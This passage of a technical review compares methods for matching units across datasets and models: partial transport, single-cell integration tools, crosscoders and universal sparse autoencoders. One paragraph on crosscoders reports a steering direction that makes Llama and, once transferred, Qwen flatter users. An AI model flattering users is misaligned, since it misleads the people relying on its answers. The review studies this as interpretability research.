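Kapoor and colleagues then compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on the same images from different random starting points. They used three methods to rank the units in early, middle and late layers by how well they align. The most thorough method removes each unit in turn, repeats the full matching and discards whichever unit hurts alignment most. This takes on the order of *n*⁴ log *n* steps for *n* units, while partial matching takes *n*³ log *n* steps for each value of *s*. Removing the units that partial matching left unmatched gave almost the same alignment scores as the thorough method.

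The third method runs full matching once and keeps the units with the highest correlations under that plan. It did much worse, because it removed units important for the alignment. Running balanced transport first and dropping the weak pairs afterwards is therefore risky, because the forced pairs have already changed the plan.

These rankings show that partial matching finds well-aligned units with little computation, but the method optimises that same alignment. As a more independent check, Kapoor and colleagues generated an image that maximally activates each unit. The two networks' images were nearly identical for the best-matched 10% of units and looked different for the worst-matched 10%. The researchers didn't know in advance which units, if any, were exclusive to one network, so the test can't show how often an unmatched unit represents something that the other network lacks.

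They also ran a version of Khosla and Williams's rotation test, in which they randomly rotated one network's activation space. Alignment fell in every convolutional layer and at every value of *s*, including among the best-matched units.

The brain data come from people who viewed natural images in an MRI scanner. The units are voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, and some respond unreliably. As Kapoor and colleagues lowered *s*, the voxels that remained were on average more reliable, although the method had no information about reliability. The result held for a second pair of people.

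Next, they pooled the voxels of two visual areas, matched them between two people and measured precision, the share of matched voxels whose partner came from the same area. Partial matching was more precise than full matching for all 15 pairs of areas. The size of the gain depended on how much it discarded:

| Areas | Full matching | Partial matching | Share of voxels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 | 42% |
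| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 | 71% |
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 | 76% |
| V1d and V3d | 0.803 | 0.878 | 76% |
| V2d and V3d | 0.638 | 0.643 | 99% |
| V1d and V2d | 0.706 | 0.708 | 99% |

The L-curve kept at least 95% of the voxels in 11 of the 15 pairs. In seven pairs it kept 99%, and precision rose by less than 0.01.

Simply dropping all voxels with a reliability below 0.3 did about as well as partial matching, with higher precision in eight pairs, lower in six and the same in one. This much simpler method needs repeated measurements of each voxel's response to the same image. A network gives the same response every time, so the closest equivalent for latents would be to train several SAEs from different seeds and keep only the latents that recur. A researcher could do this before any matching between models.

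### When the cost curve has no elbow

The slope of the cost curve at *s* is the cost of matching one more unit of mass, so an elbow marks a jump from low-cost matches to high-cost ones. If every true pair costs about 0.1 and every false pair about 0.9, the curve bends sharply once all the true pairs are matched.

If the costs are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the total cost is *s*²/2, and in steps of 0.1 the bend is exactly 0.01 at every point, so no point bends more than the others. The rule still returns an answer, but the answer depends on rounding errors or small irregularities in the data. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this happens when the curve is smooth, and that a choice near either end of the range is a common sign of it. They suggest looking at the curve and the size of the bend, or replacing the single choice of *s* with a summary such as the area under the curve. This may have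 happened in the seven pairs of brain areas where the rule kept 99% of the voxels.

A clear elbow can also be in the wrong place. In the second cell example, where the target has no B cells, the cost is 0 up to *s* = 0.7. It then rises by 1 per unit while B cells match spare T cells, and by 4 per unit once they must match monocytes. In steps of 0.1, the bend is 0.1 at *s* = 0.7 and 0.3 at *s* = 0.9. The rule therefore chooses 0.9, which matches two-thirds of the B cells to T cells. It selects the point where the cost per unit rises most, which here separates a similar wrong type from a very different one. Integration methods already perform worst on rare or missing types with a close relative, and the L-curve doesn't solve this.

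It is unclear whether the matching costs of language model features have a gap that would separate matches from non-matches. Nandan and colleagues' count of universal neurons in GPT-2 depended heavily on the threshold, which suggests that similarity declines gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

### Setting a price for language model latents

No published study appears to apply relaxed transport to the latents of language models. Kapoor and colleagues used image classifiers and brain recordings, and Suvorikova and colleagues matched language model latents using balanced transport. How well relaxed transport would work on these latents is therefore uncertain, but the earlier results suggest where problems would arise.

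With Suvorikova and colleagues' cost of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the co-activation of two latents, the penalty *t* for leaving latents unmatched acts much like a similarity threshold. At *t* = 0.6, two latents with no competitors would match only if their co-activation were above 0.7. If a latent splits into four equal parts, each part costs 1 to match with the original, so all four would stay unmatched at *t* = 0.6 and the original would look absent. Raising *t* above 1 would recover the split latent, but would also allow matches between different concepts whose latents are active together about half the time.

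The choice of masses can also make features look absent when they aren't. In the earlier example, one dictionary splits the other's San Francisco latent into four, and all the latents in a dictionary have equal mass. Suppose the transport cost depends only on direction, and each of the four matches the original at zero cost. Partial transport with *s* = 2/3 then has zero total cost and avoids the wrong pairs that balanced transport forces. But it leaves a third of the mass unmatched, including half of the bridge latent's, even though neither dictionary lacks a feature that the other has. Weighting latents by activation energy would prevent this if the split were clean.

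With energy weights, partial transport would probably discard many low-energy latents first, because they account for a disproportionate share of the transport cost. The two dictionaries would then look much more alike. But low-energy latents also tend not to recur between seeds, so the unmatched mass would mainly measure how unstable the SAEs are.

Large dictionaries make transport hard to compute. The largest layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels, but matching two models' dictionaries of 131,000 latents each requires a cost table with about 17 billion entries. An exact solution would take roughly 600 times as many steps as it would for dictionaries of 16,000. Sinkhorn's algorithm is faster, but its plans have no zero entries, so the researcher again needs a cutoff to decide which latents are unmatched.

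One way to set the penalty for leaving features unmatched is to test it on two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds. The fraction left unmatched at a given penalty is the error rate to expect from the dictionaries alone. More than half of the latents had no close counterpart in Paulo and Belrose's seed comparisons, so a penalty low enough to keep different concepts apart would probably leave much of the dictionary unmatched even within a single network.

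## Shared representations and the removal of real differences

Anchor and transport methods produce pairs of items, while other methods place all the datasets in one representation, where cells count as the same type if they end up close together. Several of the most popular integration tools work this way, and so does the crosscoder, a common way to compare two neural networks. These methods don't have to match individual items, but they all favour overlap between datasets in some way. If they favour it too strongly, they remove real differences along with the technical ones, an error biologists call *overcorrection*.

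### Harmony

Korsunsky, Millard and colleagues (2019), in *Fast, sensitive, and accurate integration of single cell data with Harmony*, start from a compressed version of the expression table and repeat four steps:

1. Assign each cell to several clusters at once, for example 70% to one and 30% to another, with a penalty on clusters that draw mostly on a few batches.
2. Find the centre of each cluster, and the centre of each batch's cells within it.
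3. Use the gap between the two centres as the correction for that batch in that cluster.
4. Move each cell by the average of its clusters' corrections, weighted by its memberships.

The first step minimises

$$\sum_{i,k}\left[R_{ki}\,\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{y}_k\|^2+\sigma R_{ki}\ln R_{ki}+\sigma\theta R_{ki}\ln\frac{O_{kb}}{E_{kb}}\right]$$

where **z**ᵢ is cell *i*, **y**ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*, both scaled to length one, and *R*ₖᵢ is the cell's share in the cluster. The second term keeps the memberships soft. In the third, *O* is the number of cells from batch *b* (the batch of cell *i*) in the cluster, and *E* is the number we would expect if batch and cluster were unrelated. The parameter θ sets how strongly Harmony favours mixed clusters.

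Suppose batch 1 contains only natural killer cells and batch 2 contains the same number of T cells. Each type starts with its own cluster, and the cosine between the two centres is *c*. If the centres stay where they are, setting the derivative to zero gives the share *p* of each type that goes to the other type's cluster:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(1-c)}{\sigma(1+\theta)}\right)$$

Scanpy, a Python toolkit for single-cell data, uses σ = 0.1 and θ = 2 by default. With σ = 0.1, the shares are:

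| θ | Related types (*c* = 0.8) | Unrelated types (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 31% | 1.8% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% |

At the default setting, a fifth of each type joins the other type's cluster if the types are related, and almost none does if they are not. In both clusters, the batch 1 cells are all natural killer cells and the batch 2 cells are all T cells, so the gap between the batches is the difference between the types. Harmony's correction shrinks that difference, so in the next round a larger share of each type joins the other's cluster. A reward for mixing thus merges a type with its nearest relative in another batch.

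Real data usually contain shared cell types as well, and Harmony often works adequately on such data. It mostly kept the two kinds of dendritic cell apart in the test by Tran and colleagues, and it was the only method that performed consistently well in Antonsson and Melsted's calibration tests. But it did poorly when Sousa and colleagues reduced the number of one kind of monocyte, or removed it entirely. That kind is closely related to another cell type.

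*Integration of large, complex single-cell datasets with Harmony2* (Patikas, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changes the Harmony algorithm partly to prevent overcorrection. The new version stabilises the penalty and makes no correction for a batch that is almost absent from a cluster. In Scanpy, this applies when the cluster holds less than one in 100,000 of the batch's cells. The change protects a cell type with no similar types, but not one that already has a fifth of its weight in the wrong cluster, which is far above the threshold.

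### scVI

Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Modeling for Single-cell Transcriptomics*, use a neural network that learns to generate each cell's counts. An encoder compresses the counts **x** into a short vector **z** and a number *l* for how much of the cell's RNA the experiment captured. A decoder receives **z**, *l* and the batch label *s*, and predicts the count of every gene. *Synthetic single cell RNA sequencing data from small pilot studies* gives the quantity that training maximises:

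$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z},l,s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{x},s)\,\|\,p(\mathbf{z})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(l\mid\mathbf{x},s)\,\|\,p(l)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The encoder outputs a probability distribution, *q*, rather than a single vector, and *p*(**z**) is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, so the second term penalizes any information **z** carries about the cell.

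*A novel batch-effect correction method for scRNA-seq data* points out that no part of this objective specifically keeps batch effects out of **z**. They tend to stay out because the decoder is already given the batch label, and storing the same information in **z** incurs a penalty.

Biological differences can disappear from **z** for the same reason. If each batch is half natural killer cells and half T cells, the batch label doesn't indicate a cell's type. **z** then has to carry that information to distinguish the types, which adds an average penalty of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, per cell. But if one batch contains only natural killer cells and the other only T cells, the label already determines the type. The decoder can then generate natural killer cells for label 1 and T cells for label 2 from the same **z**. The predictions are just as good and the penalty is lower, so the best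 solution puts both types in the same place.

scVI doesn't require the batches to have the same composition, but it uses one bell curve for all of them and so favours batches that fill the same region. *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity* (2023) warns that differences between patients and subtle treatment effects tend to get entangled with batch effects in scVI, which may hide them.

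### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial methods reward mixing directly. They add a second network, the discriminator *D*, that tries to guess a cell's batch from **z**. The discriminator learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}(D(\mathbf{z}),\,s)\big]$$

while the encoder learns to maximise it, in addition to its usual objective. If the encoder wins completely, the discriminator can only guess, and every region of the space contains the same share of each batch.

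This assumes that the batches have the same composition. If 20% of the cells in batch 1 are acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes in the pancreas, and batch 2 has none, then the region that holds the acinar cells must also hold 20% of the cells in batch 2, all of other types. Balanced transport forces wrong pairs for the same reason.

Jha and colleagues' vec2vec translator applies adversarial training to networks. Its two training sets had about the same mix of topics, so its results don't show what happens when the mixes differ.

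### What stronger correction removes

In *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of strengthening the correction. They used five pairs of datasets with large differences between them, such as mouse and human pancreas, or retinal tissue and organoids (small organ-like tissues grown in a dish). They measured how well the datasets mixed and how well clusters matched known cell types.

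One common approach is to give the KL term for **z** more weight. This raised the score for mixing and lowered the score for cell-type recovery, but the improvement in mixing was mostly an artefact of scale. Stronger regularisation had shrunk some dimensions of **z** almost to zero, so the neighbour search effectively used fewer dimensions. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread removed the weight's effect on both scores. The batch effect had remained in dimensions too small to influence the distances.

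Adversarial training mixed the datasets, but it also mixed unrelated cells. On the pancreas data, raising its weight merged acinar cells with immune cells, and the highest weight also merged some insulin-producing beta cells with them. GLUE, an established adversarial method, made similar mistakes on other tissues, although a plain model without the adversarial term separated the same cells easily. GLUE is designed to avoid this by giving less weight to unbalanced populations, but it identifies them from a preliminary integration, which can be wrong.

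A test on skin comes closest to a controlled experiment. Mouse and human samples both included healthy and diseased fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell. With all the samples present, GLUE did best at aligning diseased human cells with diseased mouse cells. When the team removed the diseased human samples, GLUE mixed the diseased mouse cells with healthy human ones much more than before, even though the mouse data were the same. Whether a disease state stayed visible in one dataset depended on whether the other dataset included it.

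The team's method, sysVI, replaces the single bell curve with a learned mixture of several, so different cell types can occupy different places. It also replaces the discriminator with a *cycle-consistency* loss. The model encodes a mouse cell, decodes it with the human label and encodes the result again, and the loss penalises the distance between the two encodings. Because this compares each cell only with a translated version of itself, it doesn't push unrelated cell types together when a population is larger in one species than in the other.

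In retina data, sysVI aligned a type of glial cell from organoids with its counterpart at the edge of the natural retina, and kept it apart from a distinct population in the central retina. GLUE and Seurat merged all three groups, while scVI failed to align the two that belonged together. sysVI mixed datasets less than GLUE and Seurat did but preserved more variation within cell types. sysVI's developers ran these comparisons themselves, though they tuned every method. Removing the diseased human samples worsened the results of both sysVI and GLUE, but affected GLUE more.

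Cycle consistency doesn't solve the extreme case, where each batch has only one cell type. If natural killer cells and T cells share the same **z**, a natural killer cell decoded with the other batch's label becomes a T cell, and encoding it again gives the original **z**, so the loss is zero even though the model has merged the two types.

Overcorrection affects published atlases too. The Human Lung Cell Atlas lost megakaryocytes, the cells that produce platelets, as well as the regulatory T cells. Li and colleagues trace part of the risk to how analysts define batches. If analysts enter dataset, technology and sample as separate variables, the model may remove too much because the variables overlap. The atlas team instead used regression to check which variables explained enough variation to be worth correcting. Li and colleagues recommend starting from existing annotated atlases, especially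 for projects with few biological controls, and using benchmarks that cover gradual differences such as disease severity. They also want researchers to record technical details well enough for analysts to replace a general batch label with known causes.

Hrovatin and colleagues add that integration may not be worthwhile when the biology differs a lot, as between early organoids and adult tissue. Analysts choose the strength of the correction according to how they think the datasets should align, so the result is biased towards what they expected. It may be better to analyse each dataset separately and then compare the findings.

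### When every type occurs in only one batch

No algorithm can avoid these failures in all cases, because sometimes the data don't contain the answer. The argument has three premises:

1. A cell's measured profile combines its biology with the effect of its batch.
2. The batch effect can have any size and direction.
3. Every cell type occurs in only one batch.

A difference between two types from different batches could therefore be biological, technical or any mix of the two. Statisticians call such causes *confounded*.

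Korsunsky and colleagues first tested Harmony on three datasets: one of Jurkat cells (a line of T cells), one of 293T cells (a line from human kidney) and one with about half of each. Harmony mixed the datasets within each cell line and kept the two lines apart. Without the mixed dataset, we couldn't tell a biological difference between the lines from a batch effect. Suppose that, in invented units for two genes, the Jurkat cells average (2, 0) and the 293T cells (5, 4). The difference of (3, 4) might be all biology, or the cells might be identical and the second batch shifted by (3, 4). Collecting more cells in the same two batches would give a more precise estimate of the difference but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

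The mixed dataset resolves this because it contains both lines under the same conditions. If they average (3, 1) and (5, 2) there, the biological difference is (2, 1), and the remaining (1, 3) is the shift between the two pure batches. This assumes that a batch shifts both lines equally. Under that assumption, two batches are comparable if a chain of shared types connects them, even if they share no type themselves.

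Other solutions also reject one of the premises. Adding the same control cells to every batch makes the third premise false, but this helps only if the controls react to the measurement as the other cells do. The mutual nearest neighbours method restricts the second premise by requiring the batch effect to be almost at right angles to the biology. Corrections for known technical causes also restrict the second premise. For example, Li and colleagues describe methods that measure stray RNA in empty droplets and subtract it from the droplets with cells. This part of the batch effect can be estimated even if the batches share no cell types. Outside knowledge, such as reliable marker genes, can also establish that two batches contain the same type.

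Harmony, scVI and adversarial methods still produce an answer when the data are fully confounded. That answer comes from the methods' bias toward overlap, so merged types in the output are not evidence that the types are the same.

### The crosscoder

Nobody appears to have applied Harmony or scVI to the activations of neural networks, but the crosscoder resembles scVI. Both use a shared code and a decoder that depends on the source. In scVI the source is a batch, and in a crosscoder it is a model. A crosscoder for models A and B works as follows:

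1. Run the same text through both models and record the activation vectors **x**ᴬ and **x**ᴮ at each position.
2. Pass each vector through its own model's encoder and average the results, which gives one score for each latent.
3. Keep only the strongest latents, as in a TopK SAE. Their activations *f*ᵢ are the same for both models.
4. Reconstruct each model's vector from these activations, using a separate direction for each model, **d**ᵢᴬ or **d**ᵢᴮ.

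An older version uses a penalty instead of the third step. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, write its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|^2+\|\mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

where the hats mark reconstructions. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the directions don't have length one. Their lengths show how much each model uses a latent, which researchers summarise with the *relative decoder norm*:

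$$\mathcal{R}_i^A=\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 suggests that only model A uses the latent, a value near 0 suggests that only B does, and 0.5 suggests that both use it equally. The comparison makes sense only if both models' activations have a similar scale, because if A's vectors are ten times longer, A's directions will be longer too.

A crosscoder doesn't explicitly reward mixing, but it has limited capacity, and that favours shared latents. Suppose there is room for three latents, and each concept has its own direction at right angles to the others. The table shows how much squared error a latent for each concept would remove:

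| Concept | Removed in A | Removed in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cooking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Legal text | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chess notation | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The crosscoder reduces its total error most by learning the first three concepts. It leaves out chess notation because that concept helps with only one model, even though it is the strongest concept in model A and an SAE trained on A alone would learn it first. The same bias can affect which latents stay active on an input. The version that Chaudhari and colleagues use ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths. With directions of length 1, a shared latent at activation 2 scores 4 and ranks above an exclusive latent at activation 3, which scores 3.

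Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found this bias in synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. They also trained a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two language models from different companies. Even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so all of them kept some connection to Qwen. A modified crosscoder reserves some latents for each model, which reduces the delay but also produces more latents that wrongly appear exclusive.

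The shared part of such a space can be accurate. Jiralerspong and Bricken found, without a crosscoder, a direction that makes Llama flatter the user. They expressed it in terms of the shared latents most similar to it and rebuilt it from Qwen's versions of those latents. Adding the rebuilt direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in a very similar way.

Chaudhari and colleagues think that a standard crosscoder overstates how much two networks share. They separately trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, on the same text. The crosscoder classified many latents as shared, although their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because the two networks started from scratch and have unrelated coordinates, so even a concept that both represent perfectly would usually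 have a cosine near zero.

Their remedy is also questionable for such models. It forces the latents it designates as shared to have the same direction in both networks. That is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but there's no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same directions. Their final counts of 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 found only in the dense model and 910 found only in the mixture of experts may therefore depend heavily on this constraint.

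### Universal sparse autoencoders

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) extends joint training to several image models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share the same latents. Each training step encodes one model's activations and tries to reconstruct every model's activations from that code. One model's activations must therefore predict those of the others, whereas a crosscoder's code can draw on both models.

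This makes the bias towards shared concepts stronger. With three models, a latent for a concept that they all represent reduces three errors at every step. A latent for an exclusive concept reduces one error, and only in the third of steps that start from the model that has the concept. If the concepts are equally strong, the shared latent reduces the total error nine times as much on average as the exclusive one, compared with twice as much in a crosscoder for two models. This bias suits a search for universal concepts, but it makes the absence of exclusive latents from such a dictionary very weak evidence that the models have no exclusive concepts.

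Joint training also assumes that a concept is active on the same inputs, in the same proportions, in every model. If one model has a feature for bridges and another has one for bridges and tunnels, no single latent fits both. The dictionary must either contain a compromise between the two features or use separate latents for bridges and tunnels. Separate latents would hide the difference in how the models group them.

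### What paired inputs solve

Both methods train on activations from the same inputs, so every input occurs in both "batches" and neither method has the biologist's version of the confounding problem. If the models' activations differ on a sentence about bridges, it can't be because one model was given more text about bridges during the comparison. The pairing is only approximate for models with different tokenizers, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had to match up stretches of text. The comparison also can't reveal a concept in either model if that concept never appears in the text.

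Even with pairing, a shared space can hide a real difference. Suppose model A represents sarcasm and model B doesn't, but B represents exclamation marks, which appear in 70% of the sarcastic sentences. If the crosscoder has a latent for sarcasm but none for exclamation marks, it can reduce its reconstruction error on B by using B's exclamation mark direction for the sarcasm latent. With both features at strength 1, the best length for that direction is 0.7. The relative norm is then 1/1.7, or about 0.59, so the latent looks shared. Chaudhari and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their measure gives 0.65 here, within the 0.3 to 0.7 range they count as shared. A larger dictionary with its own latent for exclamation marks could avoid this.

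Pairing also can't show why two models differ, because it removes confounding from the inputs but not from the training runs. Llama and Qwen have different architectures, training data and seeds, and there is only one training run of each. A difference between them could come from any of these, just as a difference between two batches could come from the cells or from the measurement. To learn how a change in training data affects a model's features, a researcher would need to train several models on each dataset with different seeds and look for differences that are larger between datasets than within them.

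## Recognising a population or feature that has no counterpart

Methods that favour overlap between datasets tend to hide items that only one dataset has. *Novelty detection* is the attempt to identify items in one dataset that have no counterpart in the other. It is difficult mainly because a match can be missing for several reasons, most of them unrelated to whether the tissues or networks differ.

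### Three reasons for a missing match

A cell type can appear to be missing from a dataset because the tissue doesn't contain it, because the sample happened not to include it, or because the cells are in the data but the analysis failed to identify them.

The Human Lung Cell Atlas provides examples of all three. Its core combines roughly 600,000 cells from 14 datasets of healthy lungs, which contain no cancer cells. It does contain tuft cells, a rare airway type, but *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease* reports that the original studies labelled them in only two of the 14 datasets. By those labels, tuft cells make up about 0.01% of the core. If a cell type makes up a share *p* of a tissue, a random sample of *n* cells has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing none. For tuft cells, this is 37% with 10,000 cells and 5% with 30,000. A dataset of average size would have about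 four tuft cells, too few to form a cluster. Ionocytes are largely absent from the tissue where gas exchange happens, so a study that sampled only that tissue would probably miss them however many cells it measured.

After combining the datasets and relabelling the cells, the atlas team found ionocytes, tuft cells and neuroendocrine cells in up to three times as many datasets as before. In many of the datasets that had seemed to lack these cells, the earlier analyses had therefore missed them.

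A gap in sampling can also make an ordinary population look new. An earlier study of lung cancer divided the cells that line blood vessels into a normal group and a tumour-associated group, with the gene *ACKR1* as a marker of the second. Mapping that study's data onto the core showed that *ACKR1* was also common in the veins of healthy lungs. The supposed marker of normal vessels marked one kind of capillary, in both tumours and healthy tissue. The original study had few vessel cells, so differences between vessel types looked like differences between tumours and healthy tissue.

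Networks have the same three problems:

| Reason | In cells | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | Healthy lungs have no cancer cells | One model has no direction for the concept |
| The sample missed it | The biopsy came from a region without ionocytes | The shared text never expresses the concept |
| The analysis missed it | Clustering put four tuft cells in another type's group | The dictionary has no latent for the concept, or splits it among several |

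Sampling is the easiest of these to fix in a network, since a researcher can run more text through both models. Failures of analysis are harder to rule out, because many latents differ even between two SAEs trained on the same network.

### Uncertainty and distance

Biologists often compare a new dataset, the *query*, with a labelled *reference* atlas. A method places the query cells among the reference cells and gives each query cell the label of its reference neighbours. If the reference has no correct label for a query cell, the method should reject that cell, usually by calling it "unknown".

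One rule uses classifier uncertainty. If 40 of a cell's 50 nearest reference cells are T cells, the label "T cell" has an uncertainty of 0.2, and the method rejects cells above some cutoff. Another rule uses distance. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from a cell **x** to the centre **μ** of a reference cluster, which takes the cluster's spread Σ into account:

$$d_M(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

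The two rules can disagree completely, because uncertainty measures whether a cell is ambiguous between known labels, while distance measures whether it is unlike anything in the reference. Suppose that expression varies along a single line, with reference T cells centred at 0, monocytes at 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A new cell type at −8 has only T cells as neighbours, so it is labelled "T cell" with zero uncertainty, even though it lies eight standard deviations from the T-cell centre. Now suppose the reference contains two similar kinds of T cell, centred at 0 and 1. A cell at 0.5 has an uncertainty of about 0.5, although it is close to both centres and is not new.

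Distance alone can't distinguish the new type from a T cell that a batch effect has moved to −8. Setting the cutoff therefore involves the same choice as setting the penalty for unmatched mass in transport, and integration has to remove the batch effect before distance can reliably identify a new type.

### Mapping new lungs onto the atlas

The Human Lung Cell Atlas uses scArches, a method by Lotfollahi, Naghipourfar and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell data to reference atlases by transfer learning*. It adds a query to an existing reference without retraining the whole model:

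1. Train a model such as scVI on the reference datasets, with a label for each batch.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. Add an input for the new batch, with a small set of new weights called *adaptors*.
4. Train only the adaptors on the query.

The adaptors have four to five orders of magnitude fewer weights than the full model, so the query can change the space around it only slightly.

Lotfollahi and colleagues tested this by removing alpha cells from three pancreas datasets and building a reference from the remaining cells. They then mapped two other datasets that still had alpha cells onto the reference. The alpha cells formed a separate cluster in which the two datasets mixed well. In a harder test, they removed natural killer cells from a reference that kept the very similar NKT cells. The natural killer cells in the mapped data still formed their own cluster, next to the NKT cells.

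Rare types were harder to recognise. When the team reduced one type to between 0.1% and 1% of the data, that type formed a distinct cluster only above about 0.5%. Lung tuft cells are fifty times rarer than that but still formed a cluster in the atlas core, so the absolute number of cells probably matters as well as their share. The reference also has to be large enough. In a dataset of about 20,000 immune cells, several cell types found in only one study stayed mixed with others when the reference was small, and accuracy improved until the reference held about half the cells.

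In these experiments, a new type appeared as a separate group in a plot. Labelling each cell automatically also requires a rule for rejection, and the atlas team tested one based on uncertainty:

| Query | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs, all cells | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Lung cancer, excluding missing cell states | 77% | 1% | 22% |

In the cancer data, the rule correctly identified cancer cells and erythroblasts (immature red blood cells) as unknown, since the core contains neither. But it also rejected 22% of the cells that did have a counterpart. In the healthy data, some of the uncertain cells were in gradual transitions between known types, and the rest belonged to types with no label in the atlas, such as 328 red blood cells, 42 chondrocytes and 7 myelinating Schwann cells, which insulate nerves.

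Some of the types without a label were already in the atlas. When the team clustered the healthy query together with the core, both the cluster of myelinating Schwann cells and a cluster of nerve-associated fibroblasts contained core cells. The chondrocyte cluster contained none. But healthy lungs also have chondrocytes, which make the cartilage that holds the airways open, so their absence from the core must come from sampling or processing.

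Summary scores for a whole query are harder to interpret. *ArchMap is a web-based platform for reference-based analysis of single-cell datasets* describes mapping cells from healthy donors and patients with pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, onto the same atlas. Label transfer called 8.99% of the cells unknown, but only 53.96% had an anchor in the reference, so the share that looks new could be about 9% or about 46%, depending on the score. The paper suggests that so few had anchors may be because many of the cells came from diseased lungs. If these anchors are mutual nearest neighbours, a cell can also lack one because other query cells are closer to the same reference cells.

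A method that is not allowed to reject anything gives an answer even when no counterpart exists. *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data*, a paper by Seurat's developers, required both Seurat and scArches to return their best label for every cell in a blood dataset. The two methods agreed on 67.1% of the cells.

Some populations that look new are only finer divisions of a known type. *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies* presents treeArches, which compares the labels of a query with a tree of cell types. In one lung dataset, arterial cells from the lung's own circulation and from the body's general circulation both matched a single arterial type in the atlas. The tree could then gain two branches under that type, which is a smaller claim than discovering two new types. The correct matches for this dataset aren't known, so the team couldn't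 measure how often treeArches was right.

### Rejection by transport

Unbalanced transport can also reject cells, because a cell with no good partner sends little mass. Zhai, Chen and Deng (2023), in *Realistic Cell Type Annotation and Discovery for Single-cell RNA-seq Data*, built scPOT on this idea. It represents each known cell type by a *prototype*, a typical vector, and transports the query cells to these prototypes using a KL penalty instead of fixed masses. A cell's confidence score is its largest entry in the transport plan. scPOT treats cells as known types, and uses them to train the model, if they have high scores and match prototypes that receive plenty of mass.

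scPOT uses balanced transport to sort the query into clusters, some of which will be new types. It then assigns each cell to the known prototype or cluster that the cell most resembles. Because this step compares each cell with known and new types together, the final decision needs no cutoff, but scPOT does need the number of clusters. It tries different numbers and keeps the one that best recovers the known types in the reference. This worked on datasets with 36 and 45 types.

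Zhai and colleagues tested scPOT on ten pairs of datasets with batch effects between them. Averaging their results over the ten pairs gives:

| Method | Known types | New types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| scPOT | 92.9% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| scNym | 94.2% | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| scArches | 75.6% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
| scNAME | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |

scNym, a neural network classifier, was best at known types and poor at new ones. scNAME only clusters the query and never uses the reference, yet it did far better on new types than scNym or scArches, which first rejected cells and then clustered the rejects. Once a method has forced some of a new population into known types, clustering the remainder can't bring those cells back.

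The accuracy for new types is probably too high. On one dataset without batch effects, scPOT scored 98.4% on known types, 93.6% on new types and only 86.2% overall. The overall score would fall between the other two if all three used the same pairing of predicted groups with true types, so the known and new scores must each use their own pairing. A new type whose cells were all given a known type's label could then still count as a well-formed cluster. The overall score is a better guide because it uses one pairing for all types. scPOT also assumes that the query contains every type in the reference, so these tests don't cover cases where the reference and query each have types that the other lacks.

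A newer method, scOT-LT, transfers labels from gene expression data to DNA accessibility data. In *Optimal transport for label transfer in single-cell multi-omics integration*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the known labels to an unbalanced transport problem so that it favours matches with consistent labels. They report that scOT-LT reliably detects new cell types.

That would improve on the 27 methods tested in *A comprehensive benchmarking study on computational tools for cross-omics label transfer*, which was published three months earlier and did not include scOT-LT. None of those methods performed well on cells whose type occurred only in the accessibility data. Removing types found in only one dataset improved 18 methods on at least one measure, and the number rose to 22 when the team also gave both datasets equal numbers of cells of each shared type. Several of the affected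 methods use mutual nearest neighbours, reweighting or unbalanced transport, which their developers had included to handle such differences.

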